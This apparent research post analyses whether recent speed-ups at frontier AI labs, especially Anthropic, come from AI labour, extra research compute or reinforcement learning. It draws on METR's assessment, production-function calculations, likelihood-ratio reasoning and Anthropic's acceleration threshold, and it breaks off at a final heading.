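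Some of these faults can be fixed. METR has considered paying participants more, running shorter and more intensive trials, or giving everyone the same tasks. Having each person work either always or never with AI would solve the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. None of these designs would show how much faster a lab develops better algorithms, because a developer can finish a programming task sooner and still have to wait for an experiment to run.

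### Google DeepMind's steady pace

AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. Even so, the lab reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had been rising steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

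At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of merged code, and METR estimates that the pace of progress has doubled. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor guide to whether a lab has sped up. How much humans steer the work may matter more, but the labs measure this differently. Google DeepMind's explanation of the Argon score is also incomplete, because "more compute" could mean a larger training run or more experiments, and the company gave no figures to distinguish them.

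Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab had released several models since the October statement, so its assessment may have changed. The two statements could also both be true of the same period, because a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace as good ideas get harder to find. The October statement is better evidence about the pace because it describes a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu's remark is a broad judgement about the cause.

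### Lead time and reliability

AI labour should increase before the models that benefit from it are released, so figures on agents' work could give months of warning. OpenAI published its mid-August figures on 6 September, and Anthropic published its August figures on 17 September. If labs published such figures this promptly every quarter, outsiders might learn of a large increase in AI labour well before capability scores could confirm a faster pace, about eight months after release. Chan and colleagues describe many of their metrics as lagging because they record automation that has already happened, but that automation affects released models even later. Job adverts also give early notice, while the headcount in an annual filing can be more than a year old before the next filing appears.

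Published figures on code and agents are good evidence that AI does much of the routine work in leading labs, but weak evidence of how much faster the labs are progressing. The implied increase in overall pace rises from about 23% to 69% when the assumed share of time that researchers once spent coding rises from 30% to 70%, if nothing else changes. Hiring data are even less reliable, because AI can either raise or lower hiring. Data on compute allocation would be the most useful addition, since they could show whether a lab had also given its researchers more chips, but no leading lab regularly publishes how it divides compute between experiments, final training runs, internal agents and customers.

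## Separating AI labour from other causes of better algorithms

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt so far to explain why a leading lab has sped up. METR thinks AI labour is now the main cause. Others attribute much of the speed-up to extra chips for experiments, or to a training method that Anthropic exploited later than OpenAI did.

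### What METR examined

METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz adds that the data covered pretraining and RL separately and included forecasts for a future model. METR worked only from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

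METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, mostly for data analysis. One evaluator had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that evaluator's work. These arrangements matter more than usual because readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR was free to state its main conclusions. METR says it saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing estimates of algorithmic progress matter most, because outsiders otherwise have to calculate them from very uncertain compute figures. Full publication might still not have settled the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations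 and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about it.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR reached a conclusion on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

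### A doubling with wide error margins

METR measured progress mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is larger than this interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the effect of choosing which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about the spread of difficulty among tasks. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

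When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 is probably too low. The lower estimate leaves less acceleration to attribute to AI labour. In the earlier example, where algorithms supply 56% of progress, algorithmic progress would have to run 2.6 times as fast as before to produce an overall pace of 1.9, but only 1.7 times as fast to produce 1.4.

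Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This judgement drew partly on the redacted evidence. METR's claim concerns only well-specified tasks, so it is narrower than AP's (2026) report that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR says that the link between these tasks and broader abilities is uncertain and that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

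### What the unreleased models add

Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, though he was always sceptical of this interpretation. A single jump could come from one unusually large model or one new method. Anthropic's unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend, because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

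The faster rate has also lasted. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic fitted a trend in April with a break at Opus 4.5 and found that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. That fit depended heavily on Mythos Preview, but METR's estimate seven months later included several more models and found almost the same ratio between the new and old growth rates.

Analysts who add unreleased models to a trend have to date them consistently. Suppose a lab always uses its models internally for two months before releasing them. If an analyst dates an old model by its release and a new one by its first internal use, a twelve-month gap between them appears to be ten months, and progress looks 20% faster than it was. METR obtained the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so released and unreleased models can be dated the same way.

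Anthropic's public statements were also more cautious than its internal ones. In August, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

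### Why METR credits AI with 80%

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is the best-supported part of its explanation, because the evaluators saw the compute figures that outsiders have to guess. It also weakens one of the explanations Todd favoured in April for Mythos Preview, that its training run was unusually large. The model may still have been larger than the trend would predict, but one large model could not explain a year of faster progress.

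The 80% share is much less certain. METR describes it as a guess about the acceleration in October 2026 and thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. If the share is exactly 80%, AI accounts for 0.72 of the rise from 1 to 1.9, so without AI Anthropic would still have been progressing 1.18 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration that METR credits to AI therefore came mostly from people working faster with its help.

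### How labour and research compute combine

Greenblatt's formula, already used to convert researcher uplift into a faster pace, is the usual starting point for dividing the credit:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by the same number multiplies the pace by that number. If labour and research compute both grow fourfold, progress is 4<sup>0.55</sup> × 4<sup>0.45</sup> = 2.14 × 1.87 = 4 times as fast. If only labour grows fourfold, progress is 2.14 times as fast, because the extra ideas have to be tested on the same chips.

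The formula gives the pace at one moment and doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find. Labs have needed more researchers and chips every year to keep a steady pace. Only growth in these inputs above the old trend speeds up progress, so "fourfold" here means four times what the lab would otherwise have had.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold uplift in labour as the benefit of every employee doing everything four times as fast, including thinking and talking. Having four times as many employees would help much less, so hiring is a weak explanation for a large acceleration. Even if each new hire added a full researcher's worth of labour, it would take 5.7 times as many researchers as the old trend would have supplied to speed up algorithmic progress 2.6-fold through hiring alone.

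Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement, and he considers quite different values somewhat plausible. He also assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of overall progress. The table shows how much the results depend on the labour exponent if research compute stays on trend.

| Exponents (labour, research compute) | Algorithmic progress with a fourfold uplift | Overall progress with a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
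|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.6 times as fast | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 2.1 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 5.3 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast | 21 |

Anthropic seemed to assume an even smaller role for labour. When it announced Mythos Preview, it said that staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey, and that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. A required uplift of 40 implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt doubts that doubling progress would take that much uplift, and suggests that the survey may have captured general impressions rather than uplift in his sense. He estimated the uplift at the time to be only about 1.55.

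The formula above lets labour replace compute indefinitely, with diminishing returns. AI's contribution would be more limited if the two are strong complements, so that ideas are of little use without chips to test them. Adding more labour would then soon stop helping. In one standard formula for this case (a constant elasticity of substitution of 0.5, with the same weights), labour alone can never make algorithmic progress more than 1 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.2 times as fast. This is below the 2.6 needed for METR's main estimate, so under this formula research compute must also have grown faster than before.

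Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses the acceleration to argue in the opposite direction. He says that labour growth has sped up but compute growth has not, and that a doubling under those conditions rules out the strongest bottlenecks. The argument is sound if research compute stayed on trend, but whether it did is disputed.

### Tadepalli's case for research compute

Tadepalli argues that a lab with more productive researchers would raise its research compute above trend. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift makes an additional chip 4<sup>0.55</sup> = 2.14 times as valuable for research. If chips still cost the same, the lab should buy more until an additional one is again worth only its price, which happens when research compute has also grown fourfold.

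On a log scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and research compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the result as 44% for AI, 36% for research compute and 20% for other causes.

METR's statements about compute are compatible with this argument. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from research compute. It also foresaw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can buy or reallocate the chips it needs. Some of the interviews support him. One researcher said that code no longer limited the work and that only ideas and compute did.

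His main assumption, which he concedes is probably false, is that the marginal cost of compute is constant, so each additional chip costs as much as the last. A lab must get more research compute by outbidding other buyers or by taking chips from training and customers, and each further chip probably requires a greater sacrifice. The lab would then buy less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. By Tadepalli's calculation, as Barlark reports it, AI's share of the combined effect reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

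A slow response by Anthropic would have a similar effect. For AI to account for 80%, the company would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment, measured in logarithms, after a full year. With a fourfold uplift, research compute would then be only about 1.5 times the old trend. Tadepalli finds such a delay hard to believe, because allocating compute is one of a lab's most important regular decisions.

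Public figures suggest the delay is more plausible than he thinks. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that Anthropic's total compute grew nearly sixfold in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. If Anthropic's compute had previously grown fourfold a year too, the company ended 2025 with about 1.5 times as much compute as that trend would have given it. If its research compute was also 1.5 times the trend and researcher uplift was fourfold, algorithmic progress would be 2.14 × 1.5<sup>0.45</sup> = 2.6 times as fast. Overall progress would be 1.9 times as fast, and AI would account for about 80% of the algorithmic acceleration.

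These inputs reproduce both of METR's figures, but this shows only that the figures are compatible with each other. The fourfold uplift is an assumption, the estimates of Anthropic's chips have wide error ranges, and the company could have given experiments a growing share of its compute. If research compute rose to four times its trend, Tadepalli's split would be right. METR has published nothing that shows which split is right, though it may have seen data that would.

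Changing the exponents in METR's favour is harder to justify. AI would deserve 80% or more of the credit if labour's exponent were at least 0.8, even with research compute growing in step. Tadepalli replies that labs spend less on research staff than on research compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. If labs spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55. But spending may be a poor guide to what each input contributes when chips are scarce and researchers are hard to hire.

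### What "caused by AI" means

Some of the disagreement would remain even if Anthropic published all its compute figures. If AI made the extra chips worth buying, one can credit their effect to either the chips or AI. Tadepalli suspects that METR credited it to AI.

Suppose uplift and research compute both grow fourfold. If the old pace of algorithmic progress is 1, the new pace would be 2.14 with the uplift alone, 1.87 with the extra compute alone and 4 with both. The table shows four ways of dividing the total increase of 3.

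| Method | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|
| Count what AI adds while research compute stays on trend | 1.14 ÷ 3 = 38% |
| Divide the increase in proportion to the logarithms | 55% |
| Count what the lab would lose if AI disappeared but the extra chips remained | 2.13 ÷ 3 = 71% |
| Credit AI with the chips that it made worth buying | 100% |

Each of these answers is correct for a different question. A government considering a limit on research compute needs to know how much the lab would slow down without the extra chips. Here, algorithmic progress would fall from 4 to 2.14, so a limit would have a large effect even though AI was the original reason for buying the chips. A forecaster who expects chips to become scarce should use the first row of the table. The last row is right for judging whether AI has started to speed up its own development, as long as the lab can keep buying chips.

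The last row also assumes that Anthropic bought the chips because of the uplift, but it might have bought many of them anyway. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. A company growing that fast can afford far more research compute whether or not AI has made its researchers more productive. Crediting AI with those chips would require showing that Anthropic gave a larger share of its money or compute to experiments when its models became more useful for research.

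The choice of method can matter a lot when both inputs grow quickly. Kwa (2026) gives an example in which a lab's compute grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.52. The research input to algorithmic progress would be 5.1 times as large, but labour's contribution would only have doubled, so a rule that counts only labour's contribution would miss most of the increase. Some of the compute growth would be on trend and would only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

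### The uplift that a doubling requires

METR published no estimate of researcher uplift, but Cotra infers one from the overall pace. Doubling that pace through algorithms alone would require algorithmic progress to speed up 2.5- to 3-fold. She widens this range to 2- to 3-fold because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. The required uplift is therefore the square of the algorithmic speed-up, between 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 and 3<sup>2</sup> = 9.

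That is the uplift needed at the start of the acceleration. Uplift must then keep rising to maintain the new pace, because a faster lab uses up the easier ideas sooner and cannot hire people much faster than before. Cotra estimates that the required uplift after several months of faster progress is perhaps 10, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure in informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, where the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Developers in its 2025 trial overestimated their speed, and people who answer such a poll are probably thinking of the tasks they now do with AI, which may include some they would otherwise have skipped.

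Kwa's estimate of uplift from code output, about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, is far below 10. Models have improved since then, but a fourfold rise in uplift within months would be remarkable. The estimates would mostly agree if the acceleration were smaller. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers' models, algorithmic progress must be 1.7 times as fast, and Greenblatt's exponents then imply an initial uplift of about 2.7.

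Extra research compute could also explain the gap. Cotra's calculation keeps research compute on its old trend. If research compute grew in step with uplift, as Tadepalli argues, an uplift of 2.6 would be enough to make algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.9 times as fast. An observer therefore cannot infer a tenfold uplift from a doubling of the pace without knowing what happened to research compute. If a reliable estimate of uplift were close to 2.5 and the pace had really doubled, something other than AI labour must have contributed a lot.

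### Reinforcement learning that arrived late

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic got the same acceleration from RL that OpenAI got in 2024, only later. Anthropic's trend break would then be part of the same one-off change as the industry's break of April 2024, and AI labour would have little to do with it.

OpenAI's scores on Anthropic's index fit this pattern. They rose by about 24 points a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, probably mostly because of RL and longer reasoning. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, they rose by only about 17 points a year. Anthropic's scores have risen by roughly 29 points a year since October 2025. This could be a similar burst, and it has lasted about a year so far, about as long as OpenAI's did.

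METR also thinks that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, when the break occurred. It acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before then, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. Davidson agrees that part of the recent speed-up came from RL making progress easier, though he doesn't say how much.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. Anthropic was already benefiting from RL in February 2025, about two months after OpenAI released the full version of o1, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same pretraining loss. Anthropic's earlier pace is also a problem. Before the break, its index rose by 15.5 points a year, the same as Epoch AI's figure for the overall record since April 2024. A lab that had not yet gained from RL should have been closer to the older rate of 8.3 points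 a year. The two indices use different benchmarks, so this comparison is only rough evidence.

A supporter could reply that Anthropic began using RL in early 2025 but did not put large amounts of compute into it until late that year. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how much compute Anthropic used for RL. METR saw the training compute for each stage and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration, which is some evidence against the reply. Anthropic's falling pretraining loss is further evidence that RL was not the only source of progress, since advances in RL do not lower pretraining loss.

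RL could still have started the acceleration, with AI labour taking over later. METR's account is close to this, because it attributes a much larger share to AI in October 2026 than in late 2025. A mixture of causes would be hard to recognise in capability scores, because the overall pace could stay almost constant as gains from RL faded and AI's contribution grew.

### Algorithmic progress that follows compute

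Whitfill, Snodin and Becker go further than Tadepalli, because in their 2025 model algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. Compute and METR's time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. From these trends and their model, they conclude that growth in time horizons should be proportional to growth in compute.

Applied to Anthropic, the model gives compute a much larger effect than the growth identity with fixed algorithmic progress does. If compute normally grows 4-fold a year, doubling the pace of progress takes 4<sup>2</sup> = 16-fold growth, instead of the 96-fold calculated earlier, and increasing the pace 1.4-fold takes 4<sup>1.4</sup>, or about 7-fold, growth. Anthropic's compute grew nearly sixfold in 2025, which would speed progress up about 1.3-fold. Compute could therefore explain most of the acceleration in METR's lowest headline estimate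 but only about a third of that in its main one.

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, which suggests that the pace should now be falling back. The unreleased models show no sign of that, although extra compute might take many months to produce better algorithms.

The historical data also cannot show that compute drove algorithmic progress. Compute, algorithmic progress, research staff and budgets all grew steadily for six years, so almost any of them could appear to drive the others. People did nearly all the research in that period. If AI agents now produce more research per chip as models improve, the old relation between compute and algorithmic progress may no longer hold. But AI agents also run on chips, so a lab with a fixed supply would eventually have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

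### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations agree about much of the past year but differ about what should happen next. The table compares their predictions.

| Explanation | Timing across labs | Anthropic's pace over the next year or two | Effect of returning research compute to its old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour | Each lab speeds up when its own models become useful enough for research | Keeps rising, or holds steady if harder problems absorb the extra labour | Small, if the extra compute was not important |
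| More research compute | Each lab speeds up when it gives experiments more chips | Stays high only while research compute is far enough above trend | Large and fairly prompt |
| Late gains from RL | Each lab speeds up when it expands RL | Falls back once RL has its full share of training compute | Small at first |
| Algorithmic progress follows investment in compute | Labs speed up in proportion to the growth of their compute | Rises and falls with the growth of compute | Large, perhaps after a delay |

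Timing across labs is the easiest of these to observe. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have strong programming agents, so if AI labour doubled the pace at Anthropic, the others should speed up soon unless their models or working methods are much less useful. The evidence so far is mixed. Google DeepMind reported a steady pace in October, and OpenAI's average rate since o3 is well below Anthropic's recent rate. But OpenAI's average covers nineteen months, so it could mask an acceleration in the latter part of 2026, when its pretraining loss was falling quickly. Anthropic may also be a few months ahead in using AI for research. If the other two had equally capable agents for a year and still didn't accelerate, that would be strong evidence against AI labour as the main cause.

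If several labs accelerated at once, the cause would be harder to identify. Labs buy chips during the same boom and copy one another's training methods, so extra research compute or a shared method could speed them all up. To credit AI labour, an observer would want to see each lab speed up after it gets better internal agents, rather than after it opens new data centres or changes its RL methods.

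Anthropic's future pace would be the best test of the RL explanation. If the gains were a late burst, growth should fall from about 29 points a year towards 15.5. With a new model every two months and the same measurement noise as in the earlier example, outsiders would probably notice the slowdown about nine months after it began. A further 30% increase in pace would take about a year to detect. A continued rise would favour AI labour, since neither a single method nor steady growth in compute should produce one. A constant pace would favour no single explanation, because uplift may be rising just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which Cotra thinks a steady pace requires, or one cause may be replacing another.

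Changing research compute while AI labour stays the same would most directly separate their effects. Suppose both have risen to four times their trend levels, as in Tadepalli's example, and the lab returns research compute to trend for six months. Greenblatt's formula predicts that algorithmic progress will slow by almost half, from 4 to 2.14 times its old pace. If the extra chips were mostly unnecessary, progress will hardly slow at all. A chip shortage or a legal limit on compute could provide such a test by accident. However, a lab would probably protect its most promising experiments, which would make the slowdown look smaller than the formula predicts.

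A lab could run the same test on a small scale by randomly assigning extra chips to some research teams and better AI agents to others, then comparing how much they reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed result. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts about whether limited compute would prevent software progress from feeding on itself, and calls for experiments to resolve it. A trial across many teams would measure how labour and compute combine in real research, although it could miss methods that help only in very large training runs.

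Published data could resolve much of the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli without an experiment. Anthropic plans to open its internal data to outside evaluators, who could publish its research compute for each quarter since early 2024 as a multiple of the starting value. If compute stayed close to its old trend while uplift rose, Tadepalli's assumption would be wrong. If compute rose in step with uplift, the formula would support his split, and the remaining disagreement would be about how to credit chips that AI made worth buying.

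## Weighing the indicators together and setting a threshold

No single public indicator shows whether compute or algorithms caused an acceleration, but several weak ones together can make one explanation much more likely than the other. The observer then has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Anthropic wrote such a threshold into its safety policy and determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

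### Multiplying likelihood ratios

For each indicator, the observer estimates how probable the observation would be under each explanation and divides one probability by the other:

likelihood ratio = probability if better algorithms caused the speed-up ÷ probability if larger training runs caused it

A ratio above 1 favours algorithms, a ratio below 1 favours larger training runs, and a ratio near 1 makes almost no difference. The observer starts with initial odds and multiplies them by each ratio.

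Even a striking figure can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Customers pay for better models whether the improvement came from compute or algorithms, so this growth fits both explanations about equally well.

The following example and its probabilities are invented. A lab's pace appears to have doubled while world chip supply has stayed on trend. The lab states that its training compute has grown at the usual rate. From that statement, an analyst calculates that algorithmic efficiency has grown faster and that pretraining loss has fallen by more than compute explains.

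| Observation | Probability if algorithms were the cause | Probability if larger training runs were the cause | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply stays on trend | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Estimated algorithmic efficiency grows faster | 70% | 35% | 2 |
| Pretraining loss falls by more than compute explains | 60% | 30% | 2 |

If the three observations are independent, even odds become 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1 in favour of algorithms, a probability of 92%. But the last two both depend on the lab's statement about its compute, so if that statement is wrong, both calculations are wrong. Counting them as one piece of evidence gives 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, or 86%. The right answer may lie in between, because the loss figures add some information. If their ratio is 1.3 once the efficiency estimate is known, the odds are 3 × 2 × 1.3 = 7.8 to 1.

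The ratios also depend on the size of the speed-up. Steady chip supply is good evidence that larger training runs did not cause a doubling, but its ratio falls to about 1 for a 30% speed-up. The odds in the example would then be only 2 to 1.

These odds compare two explanations of a speed-up and assume that the speed-up happened. If there is a 20% chance that the apparent speed-up is only noise, odds of 6 to 1 in favor of algorithms mean a 69% chance of an algorithm-driven acceleration, 11% for a compute-driven one and 20% for none.

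"Better algorithms" here includes gains from AI labour, extra research compute and new methods found by people. Separating those causes requires weighing the indicators a second time with new ratios.

### When labs choose what to publish

A figure that a lab chose to publish is weaker evidence than the same figure from a fixed reporting schedule. Suppose a lab has five independent internal measures, each with a 60% chance of pointing to algorithms if algorithms are the cause and a 30% chance if larger training runs are the cause. If outsiders picked one measure in advance and it pointed to algorithms, the likelihood ratio would be 2 in favor of algorithms.

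Now suppose the lab looks at all five measures and publishes one that points to algorithms. It can find at least one such measure 99% of the time if algorithms are the cause and 83% of the time if they are not, a ratio of only 1.2. An observer who doesn't know about the other four measures will treat the published figure as much stronger evidence than it is.

What labs choose to disclose can bias the evidence in either direction. Labs readily publish figures on how much code AI writes, which help advertise their programming agents, and this makes AI labour look more important. But they keep their best methods secret while their data centres and capital spending remain visible, which makes compute look more important.

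A lab's silence is evidence only if the lab would be more likely to stay silent under one explanation than the other. Anthropic redacted some information from METR's assessment because publishing it could speed up other developers. Such information is somewhat more likely to exist if better methods caused the acceleration. But labs always protect their methods, so the redactions should get a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1.

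### How the indicators compare

The table ranks the main indicators by lead time, starting with the earliest. Reliability means reliability for the use named in the cell.

| Indicator | Lead time | Reliability | Cost of checking | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | About two years before the models appear | High for world supply; low for one lab | Moderate; requires satellite images and permits | Hard |
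| Chip sales | Eight months to a year before release, minus the reporting delay | High for world supply; low for one lab | Low | Hard |
| AI agents' work inside labs | Months before release, if the lab publishes promptly | Good for how much routine work AI does; low for how much it speeds up progress | High; requires the lab's records | Easy |
| Job adverts and headcount | Adverts appear months before staff arrive; headcounts can be over a year old | Low | Low | Moderate |
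| Pretraining loss | Up to about three months before release, if the lab publishes promptly | Fairly high for one lab's pretraining; low for the cause unless the lab discloses compute | High; requires the lab's models and test text | Easy |
| Price per task | From the day of release | Low, because profit margins change | Low | Easy |
| A model's training compute | Usually after release, sometimes by many months | High with full disclosure; otherwise within about a factor of four | Low for a rough estimate; high for an audit | Easy, by leaving out some of the compute |
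| Capability scores | About eight months after release for a doubling; a year and a half for a 30% rise | High for a large, lasting speed-up in programming and mathematics; none for its cause | Moderate | Moderate, by training for the benchmarks |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Later than capability scores | Low for closed models, except for very large changes | Moderate | Moderate, through the compute figure |

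The indicators that are hardest to manipulate measure the world's supply of compute rather than one lab's. Better evidence about why a lab sped up has to come from the lab's own records, which take a lot of work to check and are easy to present selectively. An observer with little time should start with chip sales and capability scores, which together can show whether a large speed-up has happened and whether growth in supply could explain it.

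### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research and development that the company can meet in two ways. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, or the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations, whichever is higher.
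- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling means the same here as in the growth identity, so in Anthropic's example effective compute has to grow 81-fold a year instead of 9-fold. Readers had found the policy's earlier wording ambiguous, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 (April 2026) that the threshold concerns capabilities rather than researchers' productivity.

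At the threshold, Anthropic plans to start ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and produce regular reports that outsiders review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, treats these as commitments to pursue goals from Anthropic's safety roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets rather than hard commitments. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

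### How Anthropic came to meet the threshold

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for indicators that would show a change earlier.

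Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

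The public statement was literally true, since a factor of 1.97 is below 2, but no measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two numbers. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not.

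Anthropic then changed its position within about two weeks. In its first stock market filing, on 26 October, it said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might meet the threshold imminently. Three days later METR published its assessment, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

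On 9 November Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner and Beacon Bot point out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. They found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

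### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can decide whether a company has met such a threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy compared the pace with progress between 2018 and 2024. Before April 2024, the record on Epoch AI's index rose by 8.3 points a year. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which is 3.5 times that pace but 1.9 times Anthropic's pace of 15.5 points a year before the latest break. The first ratio is rough because the two indices differ, but only a very large error would bring it below 2.

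The advantage of using the fastest earlier progress as the baseline is clear from 2024, when the arrival of reasoning models raised the pace about 1.9-fold while AI was doing little of the research. Measured against the older baseline, that change alone would have nearly reached the threshold.

However, the fastest period in a noisy series is fast partly by chance, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Requiring three model generations helps only if they span enough time. In the earlier example, the slope through three releases two months apart had a standard error of 12.7 points a year, almost as large as the slope.

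The baseline should also exclude AI's contribution, but it is unclear when that contribution became significant. If AI was already making progress 5% faster during METR's baseline period, then a pace 1.9 times the baseline is 1.9 × 1.05, or about 2.0, times the pace without AI. A contribution too small to measure could therefore determine whether the threshold is met.

### Observed or expected progress

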